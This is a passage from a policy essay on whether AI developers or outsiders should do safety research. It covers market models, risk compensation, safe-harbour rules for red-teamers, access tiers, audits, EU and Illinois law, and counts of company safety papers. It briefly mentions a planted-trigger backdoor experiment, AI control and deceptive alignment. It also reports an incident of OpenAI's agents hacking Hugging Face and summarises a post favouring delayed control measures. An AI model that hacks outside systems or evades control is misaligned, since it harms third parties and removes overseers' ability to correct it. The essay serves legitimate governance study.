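Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a similar result in a more detailed setting. His model has one provider of a large language model and at least two competing firms that build it into their own products. His example is travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. When that happens, only the agencies lose reputation or face fines. His model covers everyday errors like this, which become rarer with more safety training, but not catastrophic risk.

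The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add, and finally the firms compete for customers. The provider's training helps every firm, but each unit helps a firm less than the firm's own training, which benefits only that firm and uses data that fits its product better.

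Each firm's best choice has the same form as in the worked example. In simplified notation,

k = max(0, K − N)

Here k is the firm's own safety training, K is the total it wants, and N is the value to the firm of the safety training the provider has already done. Suppose K is 100. If N rises from 30 to 60, the firm cuts its own training from 70 to 40, and the total stays at 100. If N reaches 120, the firm does no training of its own and the total is 120. So free help from the provider never lowers total safety, but it raises it only once N exceeds K. Tsoy's model doesn't include universities, but a safety method that a university gave away to these firms would presumably have the same effect as the provider's training.

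The provider may do less training than would be best for the industry, because bargaining over fees leaves it with only part of the value its training adds for every firm. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each negotiates separately, so they don't.

The firms, by contrast, tend to spend more on safety training than would maximise the industry's profit. Safety training lowers a firm's costs and lets it take business from its rivals, which then do the same, so some of each firm's gain is another's loss. When Tsoy also counts what consumers gain from buying the products, the firms overspend only if competition is intense enough. By his formula, that takes at least eight firms if their products are half interchangeable, or three if the products are nearly identical. Neither calculation includes the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. More intense competition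 can also reduce total safety, because it leaves the firms with less profit to spend.

A legal minimum for the safety of the finished products has no effect if it is below the level the market already supplies. A higher minimum raises the firms' effort and never lowers the provider's. Auditing the provider's model raises the provider's effort. The firms may then do less, but the total does not fall. In some earlier models, by contrast, weak regulation backfires. In both of Tsoy's cases, very strict rules reduce profits and could slow the use of AI or drive the provider out of the market. He assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly.

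In his analysis, moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider doesn't change anyone's safety effort, because the provider raises its fees to match. Adding new liability usually increases safety effort, but effort can fall if no amount of training can prevent most of the accidents, because the lost profit can then outweigh the incentive.

The model fits a travel agency's chatbot much better than a frontier developer's handling of catastrophic risks. In the model, accidents cost the provider nothing directly and the only harms at stake are ordinary ones, and the provider still underinvests. Developers would have a weaker commercial reason to prevent harms that fall mostly on people who aren't their customers.

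### How companies can turn safety gains into more risk

Even if outside research doesn't reduce a developer's safety spending, the developer may respond to a safer method by releasing a more capable model, or the same model sooner. Economists call this risk compensation. If a new method halves the danger of every model a company could build, and the company then releases one that would otherwise have been twice as dangerous as the model it had planned, the risk is unchanged.

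Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents an interactive version of a model of the safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) that Robert Trager and four colleagues set out in a 2022 working paper. The announcement compares safety research with seatbelts and bicycle helmets, which lead people to take somewhat more risk but usually not enough to cancel the benefit. Competition between AI companies makes this effect stronger, because a company that turns its safety gain into performance can overtake one that doesn't. In the model, this can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough.

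How much of the benefit remains depends on how careful the companies were before. A company that ignores safety may already be pushing performance as far as it practically can, so a safer method makes it safer without letting it go faster. A moderately careful company has been limiting performance for the sake of safety, and can use a small safety improvement to limit it less. In the model, small improvements therefore help most when companies are reckless, while only very large improvements are sure to help when companies are careful. The model can also produce cases in which a safety breakthrough raises total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers these highly unlikely in practice because they need quite restrictive assumptions.

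Some safety researchers have acknowledged this danger in their own work. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents a way of reading and steering what goes on inside a model, includes a questionnaire on how the research might affect the balance between safety and capabilities. In one answer, the researchers concede that their work may make people worry less about deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its makers' goals, and that this "may encourage AI developers or countries to race more intensely". They were answering a question about possible side effects, so their answer isn't evidence that this has happened.

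*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* describes a similar effect that works through public alarm. Visible failures worry companies and governments, which then put more effort into safety. That effort reduces visible failures, and the worry fades. The post compares this to a thermostat and gives the recent example of OpenAI's AI agents hacking the company Hugging Face. According to the post, OpenAI's safety effort had not kept up with its models, and the incident gave companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. Outside work that prevents such failures might therefore also prevent the reaction to them.

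The author concludes from this that companies should hold off for now on some measures for controlling their models, which many safety researchers would reject. Until AI systems are able to take over the world, the author would like to see plenty of contained failures, because these might lead governments to agree a treaty. This is a gamble, because the failures have to stay contained and governments have to respond well. The author acknowledges that governments may do too little or too much, and that the thermostat works with delays and jerks. The author also says that the level of effort people consider adequate may fall well short of what is needed, particularly if models learn to appear safe.

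Another version of the worry is that, without regulation, good safety research could leave a careless company in front. Where nobody enforces a safety method, only careful developers will adopt it, and if it takes time or computing power, they will fall behind. Investors then move their money to the leaders, whose more capable models also help them do research faster, so the lead may keep growing.

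The argument applies only if the safety method is burdensome to adopt. Any developer has reason to use a method that is easy to adopt or that also improves the product. Redwood Research therefore wants safety researchers to look for techniques that give more safety for each unit of usefulness lost, and warns that staff at AI companies often find outsiders' suggestions impractical. Careless companies also may not speed up when a careful one slows down. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the slower pace that would suit all three, its rivals slow down part of the way, so the risk falls much less than it would under a rule for everyone. Gan adds that the rivals' response depends on how the prize works, and that they might not always slow down.

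### What rewards developers for safety anyway

Defenders of developers reply that the market already pays for a good deal of safety. Felstead accepts that safe AI may be profitable if customers demand it or companies fear costly regulation, though he thinks competition distorts the calculation. The provider Tsoy describes does safety training even though it never pays for an accident, because it can charge more for a safer model. Reputation also gives developers a reason to make their models safe, since a developer whose model embarrasses a large client may lose that client, and others will hear about it.

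These rewards are strongest for failures that customers notice. A bank choosing a model cares whether it will leak account details. It has much less reason to care which supplier adds slightly more to the risk of a worldwide catastrophe, because it would suffer that catastrophe whichever supplier it had chosen. Some work helps with both kinds of failure, since an AI agent that takes unauthorised actions is a nuisance to a customer and possibly a sign of something worse. But when work helps with only one, customers will mostly pay for protection against the ordinary failures.

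Pressure from people who can't judge the results can also distort which safety measures a developer chooses. Redwood Research distinguishes a developer that sincerely trades safety against usefulness from one that is trying to satisfy employees, regulators or the public. The second will choose the measures that best satisfy these groups, which may not be the ones that most reduce the risk. Supporting outside research could be such a measure if these groups are impressed by grants and don't ask what they led to. Redwood therefore favours techniques that outsiders can check even when the company isn't very committed to them. It counts among these its own work on AI control, which means using untrustworthy models safely.

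Redwood also argues that a developer that cares about safety but feels rushed by its competitors will be willing to give up more for safety as it becomes more capable, because each further gain in capability benefits it less. By the same reasoning, such a developer might put some of what free outside research saves it back into its own safety work, which would counteract crowding out. Redwood expects the effect to be weaker in practice, because a developer's advances soon reach its competitors and the rush continues.

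### Evidence from other industries

Gan, Tsoy and Trager's group derived their result from assumptions and didn't measure how any developer's safety effort changed when outsiders did more. Researchers have measured similar effects in other industries, though not for safety research. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) examines how companies' own research changed when universities and other public institutes produced more in the same fields. It covers US companies listed on the stock market between 1980 and 2015 that did research and held at least one patent.

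The economists used changes in US federal research budgets that followed from the political make-up of congressional committees. These changes have little to do with scientific opportunity. Comparing university and company research directly would mislead, because an exciting discovery can lead both to do more research at the same time. The economists looked separately at universities' papers, patented inventions and new PhDs. The percentages below are for an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much something typically varies.

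| What universities produced more of | Companies' patents | Companies' scientific papers | Leading scientists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers alone | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |
| Patented inventions | −51% | −33% | −8% |
| New PhDs in relevant fields | +53% | +22% | +9% |

Universities crowded out corporate research only when they produced finished inventions. Arora and colleagues think this may have been because start-ups took up the inventions and competed with established companies, whose profits also fell. Companies at the technological frontier cut back less than others and gained more from new PhDs. The economists found that public science had a more encouraging effect in the life sciences, but they warn against generalising from it. Their paper had not been peer reviewed when it came out, and they note that earlier studies of whether public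 money displaces private research had conflicting results.

The pattern is mildly reassuring for AI safety. University safety groups mainly produce papers and trained people. If AI developers behaved like the companies in the study, the papers would barely affect how much safety research they did, and the trained people would increase it. A finished tool that a developer can use straight away is more like an invention, so it seems more likely to replace the developer's own research. But a nonprofit that gives away a safety test doesn't compete with OpenAI for customers, so the most likely reason companies in other industries cut their research wouldn't apply.

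## The case for access by right and money independent of developers

Supporters of a right of access and independent funding agree that outside research makes AI safer, but they don't want developers to control who does it, what they study or when they publish. Such control can distort the results even if nobody acts in bad faith, for example, if a company prefers researchers it already knows and leaves the others waiting for an answer. The Ada Lovelace Institute and about a dozen other civil society groups wrote around the time of Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit that companies "cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework", a statement quoted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024).

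People who hold this view also distrust voluntary promises, with some reason. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Those pledges did not concern researchers' access, but companies could drop a voluntary promise of access just as easily.

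### How terms of service deter testing

Anyone with an account can question a released chatbot, but safety tests often involve trying to make the model do something it shouldn't. To find out whether a model will help someone build a weapon, a tester has to ask it to. When Longpre and 22 co-authors compared company policies in early 2024, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others forbade most tests of this kind. The terms let a company close a tester's account, often without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, and in principle sue. Losing the account is probably more likely than a lawsuit, and it also stops any other research that depends on it. Only a fairly small group of researchers, picked by the companies, had legal permission to do this work, as several of the co-authors wrote on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website.

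Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended Southen's account repeatedly, without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it banned email addresses and credit cards, which made new accounts hard to open. In its terms, Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

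Other effects are harder to see. Some researchers choose less sensitive questions, such as testing a model's text rather than its images, or tell only a few close contacts what they have found. Much of the testing focuses on Meta's Llama models, which researchers can download and attack on their own machines. People who know someone at OpenAI seem to have more success with its access programmes. These observations come from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, all of whom had gone ahead with safety research. The conversations didn't include anyone who gave up at the start, so they can't show how much research the terms prevented.

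The comparison covered seven companies. The table gives their main policies as they stood in early 2024.

| Company | Legal protection for testers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives a reason when it blocks a user | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research; from late January 2024, some safety research too | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | Little or nothing | In general terms | No |
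| Anthropic | Security research, with Anthropic as sole judge of good faith | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | Little or nothing | In general terms | Yes |
| Meta | Security research, with Meta as sole judge of good faith | Little or nothing | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | Little or nothing | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allows stress tests but makes no explicit legal promise | Little or nothing | No | No |

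Most of this protection was for traditional security research, such as finding a way into other people's accounts. It didn't cover a researcher who got a model to produce hate speech. At Anthropic and Meta, even a security researcher couldn't rely on it, because the company alone decided whether the work had been in good faith.

### The safe-harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two such promises, one legal and one technical.

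Under the legal promise, a company would give up two possible claims under United States law against anyone who followed its published rules for reporting flaws. One is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers using a computer without permission. The other is under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids getting round technical locks on copyrighted work. The company would also treat the testing as authorised, waive any of its own terms that forbade it and, if someone else sued the tester, make known that the research was in good faith. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, and researchers would have to be able to justify their conduct in court.

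A company can't promise researchers immunity from prosecution, and in some places making a model produce certain images is a crime whatever the purpose. One proposal is therefore for governments to issue their own guidance, as the US Department of Justice did for good-faith security research in 2022.

Under the technical promise, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts that researchers use in good faith, and would reinstate any it had closed by mistake. It would not treat possible harm to the company from the findings as a reason to restrict research. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep them confidential for an agreed time (usually 90 days) where necessary, and leave other people's data alone.

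A company that makes this promise has to distinguish researchers from criminals posing as researchers. Under the proposal, researchers would register their plans in advance, naming their institution, the account they will use, a timeline and the forbidden topics they intend to explore. When the company's monitoring flags an account, staff check whether it is registered. They can suspend an unregistered account as before. For a registered account, they check whether the institution is recognised, whether the violations match the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. A researcher whom the company still suspends can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer with a deadline of, say, 30 days.

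Trusted universities or nonprofits could also vet their own researchers and answer for any misuse, much as the University of Michigan has acted as an intermediary for researchers using Meta's social media data. The developer would no longer choose the researchers, but it might still choose the institutions, and Longpre and colleagues warn that it could pick very few or leave out its critics. They would like the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that already distributes credits from developers, to help choose the institutions.

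Before the paper came out, OpenAI read a draft and extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research", although the authors found its scope unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but it relied on the same comparison of seven companies. The Future of Life Institute counts it as a strength that Meta's bug bounties (payments for reporting faults) cover catastrophic risks. A bounty pays for the kinds of fault a company has asked about and doesn't by itself protect anyone who tests for something else. Other companies may have rewritten their terms since 2024, so the table may be out of date.

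### Small models built like the large ones

Even with a safe harbour, a researcher could not see inside a closed model. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that any developer releasing a frontier model be required to publish a small "analog" model within one to three months, so that everyone could study something close to the original. The analog would have a similar design, the same training data and between 0.5% and 5% of the parameters, so the analog of a trillion-parameter model would have 5 to 50 billion. The developer would also train it to imitate the large model, a process called distillation. Anyone could download the analog under an open licence, and the developer would have no say in who studied it, what they looked for or what they published.

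The proposal works only if findings carry over from the small model to the large one. In one experiment it cites, led by one of its four authors, researchers planted a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters, then found an adjustment to its internal computations that disabled the trigger. They translated the adjustment for two larger models, the bigger of which had three billion parameters, and it cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to under 5%. In a second experiment, researchers moved adjustments from models with one or three billion parameters to one with eight billion. These increases in size are tiny compared with the jump to a trillion parameters. The proposal acknowledges that large models may have behaviours that never appear in small ones. A researcher who found nothing wrong with the small model would therefore learn little about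 whether the large one was safe.

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate the cost of an eight-billion-parameter model at $92,759: $70,053 for training, $12,290 for distillation, $8,603 for safety training and the rest for three years of hosting. They put this at about 0.1% of the cost of a frontier model, based on a figure from 2023.

The estimate looks low. The paper acknowledges that the usual scaling rules suggest training cost rises in proportion to a model's size when the data stay the same. A model with 0.5% to 5% of the parameters would then cost roughly 0.5% to 5% as much. For Google's Gemini Ultra, which took almost $200 million of computing, that would be $1 million to $10 million. The paper predicts savings from sharing data and infrastructure with the main training run, but the small model would still need its own computing. Even so, a company that can spend $200 million on one model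 can afford another $10 million for a small one.

### Secure access and independent audits

Some questions concern only the frontier model itself. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access for people who test such models:

- At the first level, evaluators send questions, read the answers and learn little else about the model.
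- At the second, they also see some internal values, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and receive substantial information about the model.
- At the third, they can examine all the internal computations and fine-tune the model, meaning train it further to change its behaviour.

For much of this work, evaluators can run analyses on the developer's machines through a special interface and receive only the results, so they don't need their own copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues think the first level of access might be enough for a minor update, while a model far more capable than its predecessors could call for the third.

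*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders examine whole companies as well as their models. An auditor would interview staff, read records of safety decisions and look at how the company uses its models internally, then publish conclusions without the confidential details behind them. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company. The paper recommends that the leading developers reach the second level soon. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but according to the paper, neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

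An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor. A supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

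Research grants raise the same difficulty, and one answer is to pool the money. Several companies, governments or donors pay into a fund, and a body that none of the companies controls chooses the projects. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project comes close to this. But OpenAI contributes voluntarily and could stop, so the people who run such a fund have some reason not to upset its donors. Taxes or a compulsory levy would remove that pressure. Public money can pay salaries and rent chips, but it can't buy access to a model that the developer refuses to share, so independent funding would achieve much less without a right of access.

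### What the law now requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission's enforcement powers would begin.

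The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers evaluators quite generous terms on paper. A company that signs must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market. They also get any reasoning the model writes out before it answers, and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. The company may not train its models on their tests without permission. It also may not sue or ban them for testing or publishing, provided they follow rules much like those Longpre and colleagues propose. It can delay publication for at most 30 business days after learning of a finding, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the danger. The company does not have to give this access if the model counts as no riskier than a suitable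 reference model.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code also requires qualified outside evaluators to assess a model for the gravest risks before release, with access that may extend to the model's internal computations. A company is exempt if the model is comparably safe to another, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank that supports outside assessment, calls the testing requirement arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting and reports mounting industry opposition. Charnock and colleagues point out that the final code calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice, and they offer their three levels as an interpretation.

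A 2026 Illinois law requires every large frontier developer to undergo an independent audit each year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have comparable laws that don't require audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

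Under the Illinois law, the developer hires the auditor, who must have technical expertise in AI safety. Before the governor signed the bill, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reported that the auditor could have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and that the fee could not depend on the findings. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary, subject to the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The auditor's report must describe whether the developer complied with the law's requirements for safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026), which is a narrower task than finding out how dangerous the developer's models are.

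Neither the EU code nor the Illinois law gives an ordinary university researcher a right of access. Under the code, a professor can apply to become an evaluator, and the company must publish its selection criteria. But the company writes the criteria and needs only an adequate number of evaluators, so it can turn down a qualified applicant. The code's promise not to retaliate also appears to protect only independent evaluators, so it is unclear whether someone testing through an ordinary account is protected. In Illinois, the professor could read what the auditor publishes but would see the underlying records only if the developer hired her for the audit.

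### Objections to wider access

Wider access could leak secrets. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its size and design. Someone who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learns how to get past them, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage such risks with temporary accounts, logs of what visitors open, confidentiality agreements and reading rooms on company premises. They think these measures would probably be enough, though some cryptographic tools that could help need to become more efficient. Their reply is persuasive for a few dozen evaluators, but a company can't host thousands of academics in reading rooms. The deepest access will therefore probably stay limited to a few people, and who chooses them will still matter.

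Access could also help people who want to do harm, such as a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. For models already on the market, Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour protects only people who can show that they obeyed the law and the disclosure rules, so criminals gain nothing. They add that the current terms discourage honest researchers from studying weaknesses that criminals exploit anyway. Judging conduct afterwards is less reassuring when a single misuse could be catastrophic, so for the most dangerous versions of a model it makes more sense to vet people before giving them access.

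The small-model proposal has a particular weakness here, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Upadhyay and colleagues rely on the model's limited abilities, a security check and a delay of up to three months. They also suggest filtering its output, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can remove the filter.

Developers can also object that providing access takes up skilled staff's time. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard procedures, so that nobody has to negotiate each evaluation from scratch, and one staff member to coordinate the work. Universities could do some of the work by vetting researchers. Companies already struggle to handle the applications they get. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers never hear back from access programmes, possibly because companies have assigned too few people to the backlog. They want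 developers to commit to answering within a fixed time and giving reasons.

A right of access would attract some applicants who aren't competent to use it. The EU code and the Illinois law address this by requiring technical expertise, and Longpre and colleagues would rely on recognised institutions to vouch for people. Such requirements can also exclude capable researchers. Longpre and colleagues cite Southen's suspensions to show why testers need protection, but Southen, a co-author of their paper, is listed without an institution and might fail the first check in their registration scheme.

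## How much safety research developers do themselves

Critics say that developers neglect safety research, but the claim is hard to test because companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, how many people work on it or how much computing power those people get. Epoch AI estimates each company's total computing power, but not the share used for safety experiments. Papers are public, so people who want to measure developers' effort usually count papers.

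A count of papers misses any work that a company keeps to itself, sometimes for good reasons. Describing a model's defences can help attackers, and publishing a safety method that also improves the product can help competitors. Some results stay private only because nobody wants to spend weeks writing them up. A count also gives a minor paper the same weight as a major one. It is therefore better evidence of which topics developers favour than of how much safety research they do.

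### Eighty papers from three developers

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, tried to find every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The three researchers work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They went through the companies' websites and searched a large preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They found 80 papers, less than one per company per month, and sorted each under the approach it fitted best. The papers fell under nine approaches. They found no company papers on two other approaches that academics and nonprofits had explored.

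| Approach | What researchers try to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Make better use of people's judgements in training, even where people struggle to judge the answer | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what the computations inside a model do | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or inclinations | 9 | 11% |
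| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce any tendency to gather power or resources | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Get a model to report accurately what it believes and how it reasons | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build AI in new ways that allow stronger guarantees | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models with a deliberate fault, such as deceptiveness, and study them | 1 | 1% |
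| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Use a model safely even if it works against its developer | 0 | 0% |

Companies may have done some research even where the count is zero. DeepMind had published a set of tests of how well AI systems cooperate, and its staff had contributed to other research on groups of AI systems. The search missed this work for reasons such as a first author from outside the company or a title without the search terms. The count probably also understates robustness research, which companies have more reason to keep from attackers.

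### Which safety research pays

To allow for unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each approach could improve a company's reputation, help it satisfy regulators or make its products more useful.

Work on human feedback does well on all of these. It makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult a customer or explain how to commit a crime. The category includes speculative methods such as debate, but Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that already work, because the return comes sooner. Robustness has commercial value too. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot took on a second personality called Sydney and threatened users. A more robust system would have avoided this.

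Interpretability research is harder to explain commercially. Few customers notice it, though it impresses potential recruits and may eventually help engineers design better models. It could help a company comply with laws that require explanations for AI decisions, but progress might also encourage governments to pass such laws. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so the number of papers may reflect one company's history and values more than any incentive that all three companies share.

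Companies also have good reason to develop safety tests, because regulators increasingly ask for the results. A company that designs its own tests can fit them to details that outsiders can't see, but it can also make them easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought it might be useful for governments and donors to fund evaluation research no matter how much companies did themselves. So a developer could have a large testing team without addressing the critics' main worry.

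They named three approaches that the companies had barely published on and probably wouldn't gain much more reason to pursue. The first was model organisms. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model may alarm the public and give regulators evidence for new rules. If one of its products later fails in the same way, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent, because it knew of the danger. The second was multi-agent safety. When systems from several companies cause harm together, nobody knows whom to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent it. The third was safety by design, which would mean moving away from deep learning, on which all the companies' products depend, to something that might at first be less capable. The British government's research agency ARIA was already putting £59 million into one version of it.

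Incentives only partly determine which safety research companies do. Anthropic's researchers pioneered work on model organisms despite the drawbacks. All three companies also began with reducing the risks of AI as an important aim, but Delaney and colleagues left values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how values would affect the choice of topics and thought profit might matter more as the stakes grew.

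They expected company research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning to increase somewhat. They thought companies would be more likely to work on control themselves if outside researchers showed that it was promising. This prediction is the most interesting one for the dispute over delegation, because outside research would then encourage company research rather than crowd it out.

### Companies and universities compared

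Whether eighty papers is a lot depends on what else the companies were publishing. Ilan Strauss and three co-authors made a broader comparison in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Their definition of safety was wider than Delaney's and included bias, privacy, policy and harm from products already in use. They used language models to help decide which papers qualified and to sort them by topic.

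Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and his co-authors gave each institution credit in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half the paper and half its citations. The table uses these adjusted figures.

| | Five companies | Six universities |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |
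| Safety and reliability papers | 255 | 438 |
| Safety papers as a share of the total | About one in six | About one in eight |
| Citations of all generative AI papers | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Average citations per paper | 78 | 22 |

Companies devoted a larger share of their published research to safety than universities did, which is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that they neglect it. Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the universities. But doing better than universities is a fairly low standard, because a company that sells language models has a duty to make them safe, while a professor who studies them has no particular duty to do so.

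The share also depends on what companies choose to publish. Several of these institutions published fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was steepest at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding research back for competitive reasons. Research that makes a model more capable is usually the most valuable to competitors, so companies have more reason to withhold it. If the companies published all their safety research but only half of everything else, safety's true share of their research would be about 9% instead of 17%. The real proportions are unknown, and companies also withhold some safety work, but 17% probably overstates the share of their research effort that goes to safety.

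The companies lead by even more in citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more for safety research than any of the six universities. But a few papers can change these totals substantially. The dataset recorded no citations for OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000. Including them would have raised OpenAI's total for all its generative AI research, 17,709, by nearly three quarters. Counting that paper as safety research would also give OpenAI credit for work it had strong commercial reasons to do anyway.

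### The topics that companies leave alone

Strauss and his co-authors were more worried about the companies' choice of topics than about how much they published. Company safety research was mostly about aligning and testing models before release. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for keywords related to risky uses of AI, such as medicine and finance, and to harms such as misinformation. They found 67 such papers from the companies, or 4% of their output. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6% (217 papers).

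The gap between companies and universities varied by topic. Universities published a little over twice as many generative AI papers as the companies, but about six times as many on medical uses (53 against 9) and more than six times as many on misinformation (53 against 8). On accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors, universities published 28 papers and the companies 24. This fits Delaney's analysis, since a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is easier to sell.

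Some subjects had hardly any papers from either side. The companies published six papers on behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery, and the universities published 16. None of them dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although Character.ai was already facing lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Only four papers in the database were about moderation and filtering, which companies use every day to stop released products from doing harm. However, keyword searches are crude. The medical search looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have missed a paper on drug doses that used none of them.

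The two studies disagree about what is being neglected. Strauss and his co-authors think that commercial pressure and concern about human extinction have drawn researchers towards speculative dangers inside the model and away from harm that is already happening. Delaney and colleagues looked specifically at preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, so they left out most of that present harm. A company that published ten papers on power-seeking and none on addictive chatbots would therefore look diligent in Delaney's study but negligent in Strauss's.

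They do agree that companies avoid certain topics partly because the research could produce evidence against them. Delaney and colleagues made this point about model organisms, and Strauss and his co-authors made it about records of how people use released products, which can reveal bias or manipulation and so help someone who sues. More staff or money inside the companies wouldn't remove that reluctance. Universities have less to fear from the findings because they don't sell the product, but they need those records to do the research.

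Both counts ended before the most recent models, and neither can show how priorities have changed since March 2025.

### OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team

For a short time, one developer, OpenAI, put a number on its safety effort. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and by Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point, to be used over the four years.

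The promise was smaller than it sounded because it was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold over the period, that amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also didn't say how much the team would get each year, which made the promise hard for outsiders to check.

The team studied how people might supervise a system that knows more than they do. In some experiments, researchers had a weaker model supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman AI. Delaney and colleagues also credit the team with using GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual neurons do in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. The team also gave grants to outside researchers.

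In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had at times struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Citing unnamed people familiar with the team, Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Leike went to Anthropic to continue similar research, so part of the work moved to another developer.

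The episode supports the critics' view that safety research can lose out to products even after a public promise. It is weaker evidence about how much safety research OpenAI did overall, because the company still had other safety researchers. It also isn't an example of outside research crowding out a developer's own, because Leike and Fortune's sources described a struggle over chips inside the company, not outsiders taking over the team's work.

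### How the work divides in China

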